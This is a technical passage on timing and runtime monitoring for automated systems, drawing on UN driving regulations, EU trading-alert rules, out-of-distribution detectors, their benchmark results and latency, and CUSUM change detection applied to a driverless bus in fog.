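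Timing under these clauses also starts with the demand. A system that took 20 seconds to recognise fog would travel 722 metres before asking the driver to take over, and it would still have made the demand upon detection. Another clause requires the system to recognise every situation that calls for a handover, again with no time limit. A third covers the conditions for switching the system on, including that the environment allows its operation. If it no longer does, the system must "immediately" issue a demand unless the regulation specifies otherwise. This clause correctly starts timing from the change in conditions, but a tester would have to choose a time limit to test "immediately". None of these clauses sets a numerical limit on how long the system can take to detect an unplanned event. Approval also involves track tests, in Annex 5, and tests on public roads, in Annex 6.

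For a planned event, such as the motorway exit where the driver has to take over, the regulation requires the system to issue its demand early enough that the vehicle would stop before the event if the driver never responded. At 130 km/h, that means at least 524 metres before the exit. The window can be calculated back from the exit because the system knows where the exit is. The system doesn't know in advance where it will meet fog, so that window can only start when the system detects the fog.

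A vehicle with 150 metres of visibility can't rely on a procedure that takes 524 metres. To deal with this, the United Nations regulation also requires the system to keep driving during those 10 seconds, adapt its speed to the weather and brake harder if a collision is imminent. If the system slowed at 2 metres per second squared throughout the 10 seconds, it would cover 261 metres, then another 32 in the final stop. The total, 294 metres before rounding, is shorter than 524 but still about twice the visible distance. Emergency braking helps only if the sensors can detect the obstacle in the fog.

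After a severe failure of the vehicle or the lane-keeping system, the system may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre at once, without waiting 10 seconds. Bad weather doesn't count as a failure under the regulation's definitions, so a system with working sensors in dense fog has to give the driver the full 10 seconds. That may be sensible when the driver has a better view than the cameras, because a car that stops in its lane in fog is a hazard, but it is less sensible when the driver can't see either.

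The same regulation does set a tight time limit for one common traffic hazard. If a slower vehicle cuts in, the system must avoid a collision whenever

time to collision > v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second and 6 is the assumed braking rate in metres per second squared. The first term is the time to collision that braking at this rate uses up. With a difference of 10 metres per second it is 0.83 seconds, so the system has to cope with any gap of more than 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 metres. Only 0.35 seconds of that are available before the brakes take full effect. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand, which gives the system some extra time to notice it. Regulators could write a similar formula for fog, with visibility in place of the gap, but they would have to decide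 how fast visibility can be expected to drop.

There are also time limits for detecting that the driver isn't available. The system has to issue a demand if the driver is out of the seat for more than one second. The limit is much longer for a driver who falls asleep in the seat. The system has to treat the driver as unavailable if it hasn't confirmed at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or head movement, in the past 30 seconds. It then gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before the demand. If the manoeuvre starts 10 seconds after the demand, the vehicle stops 64 seconds after the driver's last sign of being awake, having travelled more than 2 kilometres. The system can still drive during this time, so harm requires a second event, such as fog, that it can't handle alone. The window can therefore be long if such events are rare.

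### Regulation No. 185 and the time available

In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are UN Regulation No. 185 and a parallel Global Technical Regulation meant to work in countries with different approval systems. The United Nations (2026) sent Regulation No. 185 to the countries concerned on 30 July, and it will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

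The new rules rely less on fixed numbers. *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, reproduces a report of the forum's March session, in which the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on manufacturers' safety management, their safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes the January draft of the global regulation as having no objective, quantitative performance requirements. For example, the draft requires the system to detect and respond to relevant objects and events but sets no time limit. At least one number was added later, when a May amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), put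 a deceleration of 4 metres per second squared into an annex table that covers fallback. Regulation No. 157 uses the same figure.

The fallback is to reach a "mitigated risk condition", in which the vehicle is normally stopped with its parking brake on. Some driving features depend on a *fallback user*, a person who takes over when asked, and others do not. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a proposal to clarify that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving the operational design domain. According to another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements cover when a vehicle needs to reach this condition but not how. Where the rules set no time limit, the manufacturer has to propose a response window and defend it in the safety case.

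Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council have already proposed changes to the handover clauses, and these proposals were discussed in October (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). According to one proposal, the text doesn't clearly define when a handover started by the system begins. Suppose a car tells its user to get ready and starts the handover 20 seconds later, and the user takes control 6 seconds after that. The handover could be counted as lasting 26 seconds or 6. The proposal would exclude the advance notice, giving 6 seconds, which is reasonable for measuring how quickly the user took over. But a tester who wants to know how long the car was out of bounds still has to start timing when it crossed the boundary.

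The same group wants a vehicle to fall back to a mitigated risk condition without attempting a handover if there is too little time for one. If the vehicle does attempt a handover, it would have to abandon the attempt and fall back if the user isn't ready when the "time available for transition" expires. A vehicle travelling like the bus, with 1.8 seconds left before it has to brake, would have to stop at once. Under the older regulation, it would have to give the driver at least 10 seconds unless something had failed.

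This approach fits the hazard better than a fixed time, but it makes the test harder. Testers can use a stopwatch to check whether a system waited 10 seconds, but to check whether it correctly judged the time available, they need their own estimate of how soon harm could have occurred, and the manufacturer may disagree with it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the United Kingdom has also found requirements in Regulation No. 185 that lack specific assessment provisions. The group that will consider changes is due to first meet in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver its drafts.

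### Five seconds for trading algorithms

Financial regulators have set a time limit for a step that the lane-keeping rules leave open. Article 16 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time for signs of disorderly trading. Their systems must generate an alert "within five seconds after the relevant event". The rule applies to both learned models and fixed instructions. *Article 12 General monitoring obligations*, in the handbook of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), sets the same limit for trading venues.

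The time limit runs from the event itself, so any delay in detecting the event counts toward it. The firm has to define the event precisely enough to time it, which means replacing a vague term like "disorderly trading" with something measurable, such as more than 100 orders in a second or a price 5% away from the last trade. The limit covers only the alert. The firm must then take remedial action "as soon as possible", which may include an orderly withdrawal from the market, but the article doesn't specify a number of seconds for this.

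Whether five seconds is fast enough depends on the algorithm. Suppose a faulty price feed causes one to send 200 buy orders a second, each worth €10,000. It spends €2 million a second, so it will have spent €10 million if the alert arrives at the five-second limit. If the firm could absorb €30 million of unwanted purchases, it would have 15 seconds before harm occurs, which leaves 10 seconds after the alert to respond. A trader who needs 40 seconds to understand the alert and stop the algorithm would let the total reach €90 million. An automatic stop one second after the alert would limit it to €12 million. For an algorithm that places one order an hour, the trader's 40-second response would be fast enough. The same calculation can set the halt time for an AI agent that sends emails or deletes files, by counting actions instead of euros.

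Some harms happen too fast for an alert to prevent them. A single mistaken order might be large enough to cause the whole loss, and the exchange may fill it within milliseconds. For this reason, the European Commission regulation treats real-time alerts as one of several controls. Firms must also check orders before submitting them, when they can still block an order without losing money. The response window then lasts until the order leaves the firm, and the firm must hold the order until the check finishes, however long that takes. This slows trading somewhat, and it isn't possible for a car, which can't delay the arrival of fog.

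The article also requires firms to test their communication channels periodically, including the procedures for contacting staff outside trading hours, so that people with enough authority can reach one another "in time" in an emergency. A firm with the €30 million limit could define "in time" in seconds. Its alert uses up to 5 of the 15 seconds, so a contact procedure that takes a minute fails the test even if it reaches everyone.

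## Detecting a single out-of-bounds input

A detector assigns each input x a numerical *score* a(x), which is higher for more suspicious inputs. It raises an alarm if a(x) ≥ λ, where λ is a threshold.

Of the common detectors, only the range check compares an input with the written limits. The others measure how much an input differs from the training data, so they detect out-of-distribution inputs. Engineers use them when no sensor can measure a limit directly. For example, the bus has to judge fog from its camera images. Researchers published most of these methods between 2017 and 2022, and newer detectors often build on them.

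### Thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

Engineers usually set the threshold λ using only acceptable inputs, because they have plenty of those and can't collect a representative sample of everything else. For example, they might score 1,000 acceptable images not used to build the detector and set λ just above the 950th-lowest score. The detector then raises a false alarm on 50 of the 1,000 images, or 5%.

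A higher threshold reduces false alarms but causes more misses and can delay the alarm. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, counts the steps from the start of an anomaly to the first alarm. One detector's threshold was its highest score on a set of normal runs. During anomalies, many of its scores were higher than at the same moment in a normal run but often stayed below the threshold until late in the run. A detector can therefore rank inputs well and still raise its alarm too late.

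Most benchmarks measure only the ranking. Their main figure is *AUROC*, the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. Suppose four familiar images score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four unfamiliar ones score 4, 5, 7 and 8. The unfamiliar image scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%.

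The other common figure is *FPR95*, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Its meaning depends on which inputs count as positive. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark, counts unfamiliar images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. Other researchers count familiar images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses when it accepts 95% of the familiar ones.

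The two definitions can give different results for the same scores. With only four images of each kind, reaching 95% requires getting all four right. A threshold of 4 catches every unfamiliar image and raises one false alarm, so FPR95 is 25% by the first definition. Accepting every familiar image requires a threshold above 6, which misses the unfamiliar images that scored 4 and 5, so FPR95 is 50% by the second definition.

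Neither version describes a setting the bus could use. At 20 pictures a second, a 5% false alarm rate means one false alarm every second. The bus is allowed only one in 1,000 hours of driving, which is one in 72 million pictures. No detector comes close to that on single pictures, so engineers have to combine the scores of several pictures before letting an alarm stop the bus.

### Range checks

A range check compares each measured quantity xⱼ with a lower limit lⱼ and an upper limit uⱼ. Its score is the largest amount by which any quantity exceeds a limit:

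a(x) = maxⱼ max(lⱼ − xⱼ, xⱼ − uⱼ).

The check raises an alarm if the score is above zero. In the landing study by Dario and colleagues, the aircraft's roll must be between −10° and 10°, its pitch between −8° and 0°, and its sideways angle from the runway's centreline between −4° and 4°. An aircraft with a roll of 4°, a pitch of −3° and a sideways angle of 4.6° gets −6, −3 and 0.6 for the three quantities. The score is 0.6, so the check raises an alarm.

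A range check takes two comparisons per quantity, which any modern processor completes in well under a microsecond, so nearly all the delay comes from the sensor. The check is also easy to verify, because an engineer can read its rules. But it covers only what the system can measure.

### Softmax probability and energy

*Maximum softmax probability*, which dates from 2017, uses the confidence that a classifier calculates from its raw scores fᵢ, and treats low confidence in the best answer as suspicious:

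a(x) = 1 − maxᵢ exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

The *energy score*, from 2020, uses the raw scores without converting them into shares:

a(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ).

Suppose the thresholds are 0.3 for softmax and −3 for energy. The two detectors then treat three images very differently:

| Raw scores | Softmax score | Energy score | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **5, 2, 2, 2** | 0.13 | −5.1 | Neither |
| **−5, −8, −8, −8** | 0.13 | 4.9 | Energy only |
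| **5, 5, 5, 5** | 0.75 | −6.4 | Softmax only |

The second image matches none of the answers well, but the softmax score doesn't reflect this because the best answer still leads by 3. The third image matches all four answers equally well, which counts as evidence that it is in bounds under the energy score. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, call the height of the raw scores their *level* and the lead of the best answer its *sharpness*. They show that neither can generally be determined from the other, so a detector that uses only one will miss some inputs that the other would reveal.

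### Distances between features

A neural network reduces an image to a list of numbers, called its *features*, before it produces an answer. Images that the network treats as similar have similar features. A detector can therefore measure how far a new image's features, z, are from those of the training images.

The *Mahalanobis distance*, which the DLR team used on simple image measures, also works on features. Since each class of object has its own cluster, the detector uses the distance to the nearest one:

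a(x) = minᵢ √[(z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ)],

where μᵢ is the average of class i and Σ is a matrix that describes how the features vary together within a class. Take two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Cars have an average of (2, 0) and lorries of (6, 0), and the threshold is 3. An image at (3, 1) is one standard deviation from the cars in one feature and two in the other, which gives a distance of √5, or 2.2. The detector accepts it. An image at (4, 1.5) is √13, or 3.6, from both classes and causes an alarm.

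This method assumes that each class forms a compact, roughly oval cluster. *Nearest-neighbour* detection, from 2022, makes no such assumption. It scales every feature list to length one and measures the distance to the k-th closest training image:

a(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖.

Suppose k is 3 and the threshold is 0.3. If the three closest training images are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.22 away from an input, the score is the third distance, 0.22, and the detector raises no alarm. If they are 0.12, 0.45 and 0.52 away, the score is 0.52 and it raises an alarm. With k = 1, the detector would have accepted the second input because of a single odd training image. The detector must store the training features and search them for every new input, so it needs more memory and time as the training set grows.

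### Reconstruction error

An *autoencoder* is a network that compresses an input and then tries to rebuild it. Engineers train it on acceptable inputs only, in the hope that it will rebuild anything else badly. The score is the average squared difference between the n original values xⱼ and the rebuilt values x̂ⱼ:

a(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)².

For example, if a picture has four pixels of brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and the autoencoder returns 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the score is 0.005. A foggy picture with pixels of 0.7, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8 might come back as 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, which gives a score of 0.053. With a threshold of 0.02, only the foggy picture causes an alarm.

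An autoencoder can fail to flag dense fog, because fog removes detail and the autoencoder can sometimes rebuild a plain grey picture accurately without having seen one in training. It is also a second network that has to share the computer with the main model. Some detectors save time by running only the compressing half of the autoencoder and checking whether the compressed values are unusual.

### Conformal p-values

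The scores above have different scales, so a value of 3 means nothing until an engineer has compared it with the scores of acceptable inputs. A *conformal p-value* makes this comparison directly. Engineers calculate any of the scores for n acceptable inputs, the *calibration set*, and the p-value of a new input is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ a(x)) / (n + 1).

A low p-value suggests that the input is out of bounds. If three of 99 calibration images score at least as high as the new one, p is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04, and a detector that raises an alarm at p ≤ 0.05 would raise one. Looking up a score in a sorted list is fast, taking about ten comparisons for 1,000 scores.

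The advantage is a guarantee on false alarms. If a new acceptable input comes from the same source as the calibration set, the chance that p is 0.05 or lower is at most 5%, however poor the underlying score. The method doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch out-of-bounds inputs, because p-values based on a score that can't distinguish fog from clear air can't distinguish them either.

The size of the calibration set also limits how rare a false alarm can be. The lowest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so 99 images can't support a false alarm rate below 1%. For a rate of one in 72 million, the bus would need at least 72 million calibration images, or 1,000 hours of acceptable driving. The guarantee would also fail if the buses moved to a city that looks different.

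### How the detectors rank

Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods and found no single winner. They divided the unfamiliar images into *near* and *far* sets. For a classifier of ten kinds of object, the near images show other objects, and the far ones show digits, textures or whole scenes. The table gives the AUROC for the older detectors on that classifier (CIFAR-10) and on one with 1,000 classes (ImageNet):

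| | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Softmax** | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| **Energy** | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| **Mahalanobis** | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| **Nearest neighbour** | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

Nearest neighbour was the best of the four methods on CIFAR-10. On near images for ImageNet, it did worse than plain softmax, and the Mahalanobis distance was little better than guessing. The ImageNet gap between near and far exists partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted those sets by how difficult they were for detectors.

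Newer detectors often use *vision-language models*, which match pictures with written descriptions, and they have almost solved the far problem on these benchmarks. *Vision Also You Need* (2026), which adds a multimodal language model, reports an average AUROC of 99.56% and an FPR95 of 4.33% on far images. Near images remain difficult. The method in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) has an AUROC of 96.7% and an FPR95 of 18% on textures, but an AUROC of 84.2% and an FPR95 of 61% on NINCO, a hand-picked near set for ImageNet. For the bus, visibility of 140 metres when the limit is 150 is a near case, so the far results are little evidence of whether a detector would catch it.

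De la Jara and colleagues tested whether the detector that performs best on one set of familiar images also performs best on others. They ran seven detectors on 17 sets, including photographs of birds, satellite images and line drawings. They measured FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Every detector had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set, and even the most consistent detector reached 89% on its worst set.

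Level and sharpness explain many of the reversals. On the bird photographs, score level separated familiar from unfamiliar images almost perfectly. A detector that used the highest raw score had an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for a softmax detector, which discards the level. On ImageNet, sharpness was more useful and the softmax detector did better. Changing only the vision-language model also changed which detector was best in 7 of 13 comparisons.

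Their remedy is to convert the original score, the level and the sharpness into percentiles among familiar images, then use the most suspicious of the three. This reduced the softmax detector's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%, which still leaves many misses. They recommend reporting the worst result as well as the average, and retesting a detector whenever the familiar inputs or the model change. A team can use a public ranking to shortlist detectors, but has to use its own data to choose among them.

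### How long the detectors take

Softmax and energy scores take almost no extra time to compute because the model has already calculated the raw scores. *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) gives run times for four image classifiers. Softmax added at most 1% to the classifier's own run time, and energy added at most 5%. The Mahalanobis distance added between 18% and 112%.

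The hardware matters at least as much as the method. These are average times in milliseconds for a small classifier, ResNet-18, on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. The Jetson Nano is a small, cheap computer for robots, and the workstation has an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card:

| | Jetson Nano, main processor | Jetson Nano, graphics processor | Workstation, graphics processor |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Classifier alone** | 56 | 5.9 | 0.15 |
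| **With nearest neighbour** | 65 | 13 | 1.0 |
| **With Mahalanobis** | 473 | 46 | 1.2 |

The Mahalanobis figures are for an early version that slightly alters each picture before scoring it, which takes several extra passes through the network. The distance calculations take only about 2.4 of the 473 milliseconds. At 25 metres per second, the bus travels 12 metres in 473 milliseconds, compared with 1.6 metres in the time the nearest-neighbour detector takes on the same processor.

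These averages come from processing 32 pictures at once and dividing the total time by 32. This is efficient, but a vehicle can't wait for a full batch. The bus's camera takes 20 pictures a second, so collecting 32 takes 1.6 seconds, which is all the time the bus has to start braking after it enters the fog. Zhang and colleagues timed their detectors on batches of 200 pictures, which the same camera would take ten seconds to collect. Engineers therefore have to repeat such measurements with one picture at a time.

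NVIDIA's *Jetson Benchmarks* lists single-input times on a newer Jetson board of 0.64 milliseconds for a ResNet classifier and 11.67 milliseconds for a network that locates objects. These are the manufacturer's own figures for the models without a monitor.

Yuhas and colleagues started from the time requirement and adjusted their detectors to meet it. They used small robot cars carrying a Jetson Nano or a Raspberry Pi 4B in a model town, and added artificial rain, snow and brightness changes to the images. One detector detects unusual values in an autoencoder's compressed version of each image, and the other detects unusual motion between successive images. They used a search program to test different image sizes and ways of shrinking the images, then reduced the numerical precision of the best candidates.

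Small images were fast to process, but a detector using them could miss one kind of problem completely. With 26 by 26 pixel colour images, the autoencoder detector had an AUROC of 0.82 for brightness and 0.5 for rain, which is no better than guessing. The team combined the two scores using the harmonic mean, which penalises a detector more heavily than the ordinary average does for failing at one task. The harmonic mean here is 0.62, compared with an ordinary average of 0.66.

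On the Raspberry Pi's main processor, the original motion detector took 121 milliseconds per inference, or about 8 inferences a second. Tuning cut that time by 32% to 84%, to between 82 and 20 milliseconds. In the team's headline results, tuning cut the autoencoder detector's response time by 37.5% with a 3.5% loss of AUROC, and the motion detector's by 51.2% with a 0.7% loss. On the Jetson's graphics processor, lowering precision from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers often made inference slower, probably because the conversion took time.

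Duckietown (2025), the project behind the robot cars, describes later work that compressed two autoencoder detectors for the Jetson Nano. The compression cut computing time by 20% on the graphics processor and 28% on the main processor, while AUROC stayed within 5% of the original.

If a detector is slower than the camera, unprocessed pictures accumulate and the delay grows beyond the time needed to process one picture. If 20 pictures arrive each second and the detector processes 8, it has a backlog of 120 after ten seconds, and the newest picture will wait 15 seconds for its turn. The software should discard old pictures and always process the latest one. A bench test on one picture, or on a computer running nothing else, would not reveal the backlog. Yuhas and colleagues note that their Jetson figures assume no other program is competing for the computer's resources.

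### Unfamiliar inputs or wrong answers

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that most of this research has the wrong aim. In their view, a monitor exists to stop the model's errors from causing harm, so researchers should judge it by how many wrong answers it rejects and how many correct ones it accepts. An input's unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for whether the model gets it wrong, and unfamiliarity is hard to define. When they brightened a set of test pictures in three steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%, but these figures don't show at which step the pictures became unfamiliar.

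They tested how good the substitute is by simulating a perfect detector, one that rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They could do this because they knew where each image came from. They tried it on 54 combinations of classifier, familiar images and unfamiliar images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also makes mistakes on familiar images. When the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered to fool the classifier, the detector missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

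Guérin and colleagues then compared six real detectors and found that their ranking at detecting unfamiliar images differed from their ranking at detecting the model's errors. A team that chose its monitor from an AUROC table could therefore pick the wrong one. Following their argument, they also removed the training images that the model gets wrong before building the monitor, and one method then caught 77% of errors instead of 75%. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, has the same aim.

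The objection is a sound criticism of the benchmarks, because a high AUROC on unfamiliar images isn't evidence that a system is safe. But it doesn't show that a deployed system should look only for errors. The classifier was right on four out of five of the pictures brightened by one step, so a perfect error monitor would accept most of them. If the written limits exclude that brightness, the system should still respond, because nobody has established how it behaves there.

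An error monitor also depends on the model it is checking. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) describe a network that marks points such as runway corners and estimates its uncertainty about each (*Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*). They warn that engineers can trust these estimates only on data to which the model generalises well.

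They therefore added a geometric check adapted from satellite navigation. The system works out the aircraft's position and attitude from the marked corners, calculates where the real runway's corners would appear from there, and compares the two sets. Four corners give eight coordinates, and position and attitude account for six unknowns, which leaves two degrees of freedom for detecting a mismatch. If the errors follow the bell curve the method assumes, the sum of the squared mismatches, measured in units of the estimated uncertainty, exceeds 9.2 only 1% of the time. The check catches corners that don't fit together, but it would miss four wrong corners that happen to match the view from some other position.

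*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* notes that EASA's guidance already separates monitoring of the input, the output and the model's internal representation of the situation. Keeping the aims separate also helps with repairs. If a model has trouble with a rare road sign, more training images might help, but Hodge and colleagues point out that a model can also fail to learn a sign because its developers chose the wrong training settings, which more images may not fix.

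Errors are also a poor starting point for a timed test because they may come and go from one picture to the next, so testers would have no clear moment to start timing.

### Three monitors for one landing system

Dario and colleagues put all three aims into one system, a small network that finds the runway in a picture taken during landing. A range check first compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the written limits. A distribution monitor then calculates the four image measures from the DLR tests and rejects a picture if any of them is extreme compared with the training pictures. After the network runs, an error monitor checks whether its internal values fall inside boxes drawn around the values from correct training detections.

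The team tested the monitors on 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network was wrong on 20.2% of them. The table converts the results to a rate per 1,000 pictures. The last column, calculated from the study's figures, shows how many wrong answers a monitor would catch if it rejected the same number of pictures at random:

| | Wrong answers caught | Wrong answers missed | Correct answers rejected | Caught by random rejection |
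|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Written limits** | 46 | 156 | 159 | 41 |
| **Distribution** | 41 | 161 | 150 | 39 |
| **Model errors** | 40 | 162 | 66 | 21 |
| **All three** | 97 | 105 | 311 | 82 |

The three monitors together caught about half of the wrong answers, and each caught some that the others missed. Dario and colleagues take this as evidence that the monitors' aims are complementary. But the range check and the distribution monitor did only slightly better than random rejection, and the difference could be luck. Only the error monitor clearly picked out wrong answers, at almost twice the random rate. On ordinary pictures, the results support Guérin and colleagues, because neither a crossed limit nor an unusual image was a good sign that this network had made a mistake.

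The range check is meant to enforce the written limits, so the 159 correct answers per 1,000 that it rejected don't count as false alarms.

When the team added heavy noise to the pictures, the network was wrong on 82% of them. The distribution monitor rejected every picture, but the error monitor rejected only 13%, and the network had read about two-thirds of those correctly. This is probably because the error monitor examines the runways the network has found, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds none. The range check could not have helped, because noise in a picture doesn't change the aircraft's recorded position. The written limits also exclude fog and rain, but the system couldn't enforce that because it had no weather data.

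The distribution monitor performed much worse on mildly damaged pictures. Under light defocus blur, it rejected 30% of the pictures the network got wrong and 35% of those the network got right. The monitor responds to unusual pictures whether or not the network gets them wrong, and light blur changes the four image measures only slightly.

The order of the monitors affects the detection delay. The range check and the distribution monitor can raise an alarm before the network has run, while the error monitor needs the network's output. Running the faster checks first saves time on the pictures they reject but adds a little time to every picture they accept.

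With all three monitors active, the system rejected 41% of the ordinary pictures, though the network had been right on three-quarters of the rejected pictures. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors make the system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

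## Detecting a change across a stream of inputs

If the driverless bus had a faster camera that took 30 pictures a second, a detector that wrongly flags 5% of acceptable pictures would raise 1.5 false alarms a second. Combining the scores of successive pictures makes false alarms rarer, but every way of doing this uses up part of the response window.

### Several alarms in a row

The simplest rule waits for three high scores in a row. If the pictures are independent and each has a probability p of scoring too high, the average wait for a false run of three is

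(1 − p³) / ((1 − p)p³).

With p = 0.05, this is 8,420 pictures, or 4.7 minutes. In fog, the rule adds two pictures, or 0.07 seconds, to the delay, during which the bus travels 1.7 metres.

The delay is that short only if every foggy picture scores above the threshold. If 60% of them do, it takes nine pictures on average to get three high scores in a row. Three in a row is also far too few for the bus, which is allowed only one false alarm in 1,000 hours, or 108 million pictures. Meeting that limit requires seven high scores in a row. If 60% of foggy pictures score high, that takes 87 pictures on average, or 2.9 seconds, which is longer than the 1.3 seconds the bus has for detection.

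Successive pictures aren't independent either. Low sun or a drop of water on the lens raises the score of every picture until it goes away. If 5% of acceptable pictures still score too high, but after one high score the next is also high 80% of the time, high scores come in bursts that last five pictures on average. A new burst starts once in 100 pictures, and 64% of bursts reach three pictures, so the bus gets a false alarm every 5 seconds instead of every 4.7 minutes. Requiring seven high scores in a row only lengthens the interval to 13 seconds.

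In *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, Guo and Su (2026) found this kind of dependence in software that predicts how nearby vehicles will move. Its errors switched between low and high levels, even in ordinary traffic. When cars followed one another on a motorway, the probability of a switch was 0.15 per step, so each level lasted six or seven steps on average. Among crowds of pedestrians it was 0.91, so the level changed at almost every step. The same setting of a three-in-a-row rule is unlikely to suit both places. Engineers can find the actual false alarm rate by running the rule on long recordings of acceptable driving, with the pictures in their original order.

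### Adding up the evidence with CUSUM

Counting alarms also discards information, since a score just below the threshold counts for nothing. *CUSUM*, short for cumulative sum, uses the size of every score. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial inspection. It needs two distributions, f₀ for the scores in acceptable conditions and f₁ for the scores after the change. Each new score xₙ adds the logarithm of their ratio to a running total,

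ℓ(xₙ) = log(f₁(xₙ) / f₀(xₙ))

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ)), with W₀ = 0,

and the monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. On average ℓ is negative before the change and positive after it. Without the floor at zero, an hour of clear weather would push the total so low that the monitor would take a very long time to react to fog.

To run CUSUM by hand, rescale the scores so that acceptable pictures average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and assume that fog raises the average to 1 without changing the spread. If both distributions are bell curves, ℓ(x) is simply x − 0.5. Here the fog begins at the fifth picture and b is 3:

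| Picture | Conditions | Score | ℓ | Running total W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Clear | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| **2** | Clear | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **3** | Clear | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| **4** | Clear | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| **5** | Fog | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **6** | Fog | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 |
| **7** | Fog | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| **8** | Fog | 1.3 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| **9** | Fog | 0.9 | 0.4 | 3.2, alarm |

The alarm goes off on the fifth foggy picture. The three-in-a-row rule would not have raised an alarm by then, because only picture 7 exceeds 1.64, the threshold that would flag 5% of acceptable pictures.

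A threshold of 3 keeps the example short, but it would give a false alarm about once every 120 acceptable pictures, or every four seconds. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, a survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), illustrates the trade-off with a shift of only a tenth of a standard deviation, too small to see in a plot of the data. With a threshold of b = 2, CUSUM detected the shift after 60 observations. A threshold of b = 1 would have detected it sooner but raised a false alarm long before the change.

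### Lorden's and Moustakides's results

*Quickest change detection* is the theory of finding the rule that detects a change with the shortest delay for a given false alarm rate. Its measure of false alarms is the *average run length*, the mean number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Delay is harder to define because it depends on when the change occurs and on the earlier observations. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a history of the mathematician Gary Lorden's work, no single rule that meets a required average run length gives the shortest expected delay for every possible change time.

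In 1971 Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst case. For an alarm at time τ and a change at time n, the *worst-case expected delay* is

supₙ ess sup Eₙ[(τ − n)⁺ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁].

The expectation averages the delay over the observations after the change. The two suprema then take the worst case over the earlier observations and the time of the change. For CUSUM, the worst earlier observations are those that leave the running total at zero.

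Lorden proved that CUSUM comes as close as one likes to the best possible worst-case delay as false alarms become rarer. George Moustakides proved in 1986 that, with a slight change to the recursion, CUSUM is exactly optimal at every false alarm rate. Xie and colleagues also give the approximate delay when false alarms are rare:

expected delay ≈ log(average run length) / D,

where D is the average of ℓ after the change, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the fog example D is 0.5. For one false alarm in 108 million pictures, the threshold b is log(108 million), or 18.5, and the expected delay is 37 pictures, or 1.2 seconds.

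Because of the logarithm, making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five pictures to the delay. A better score shortens the delay much more than accepting more frequent false alarms does, because D grows with the square of the shift. If fog raised the average score by 2 standard deviations instead of 1, the expected delay would fall from 37 pictures to about 9. Improving the single-picture detector is therefore usually a better first step towards a faster alarm than lowering the threshold.

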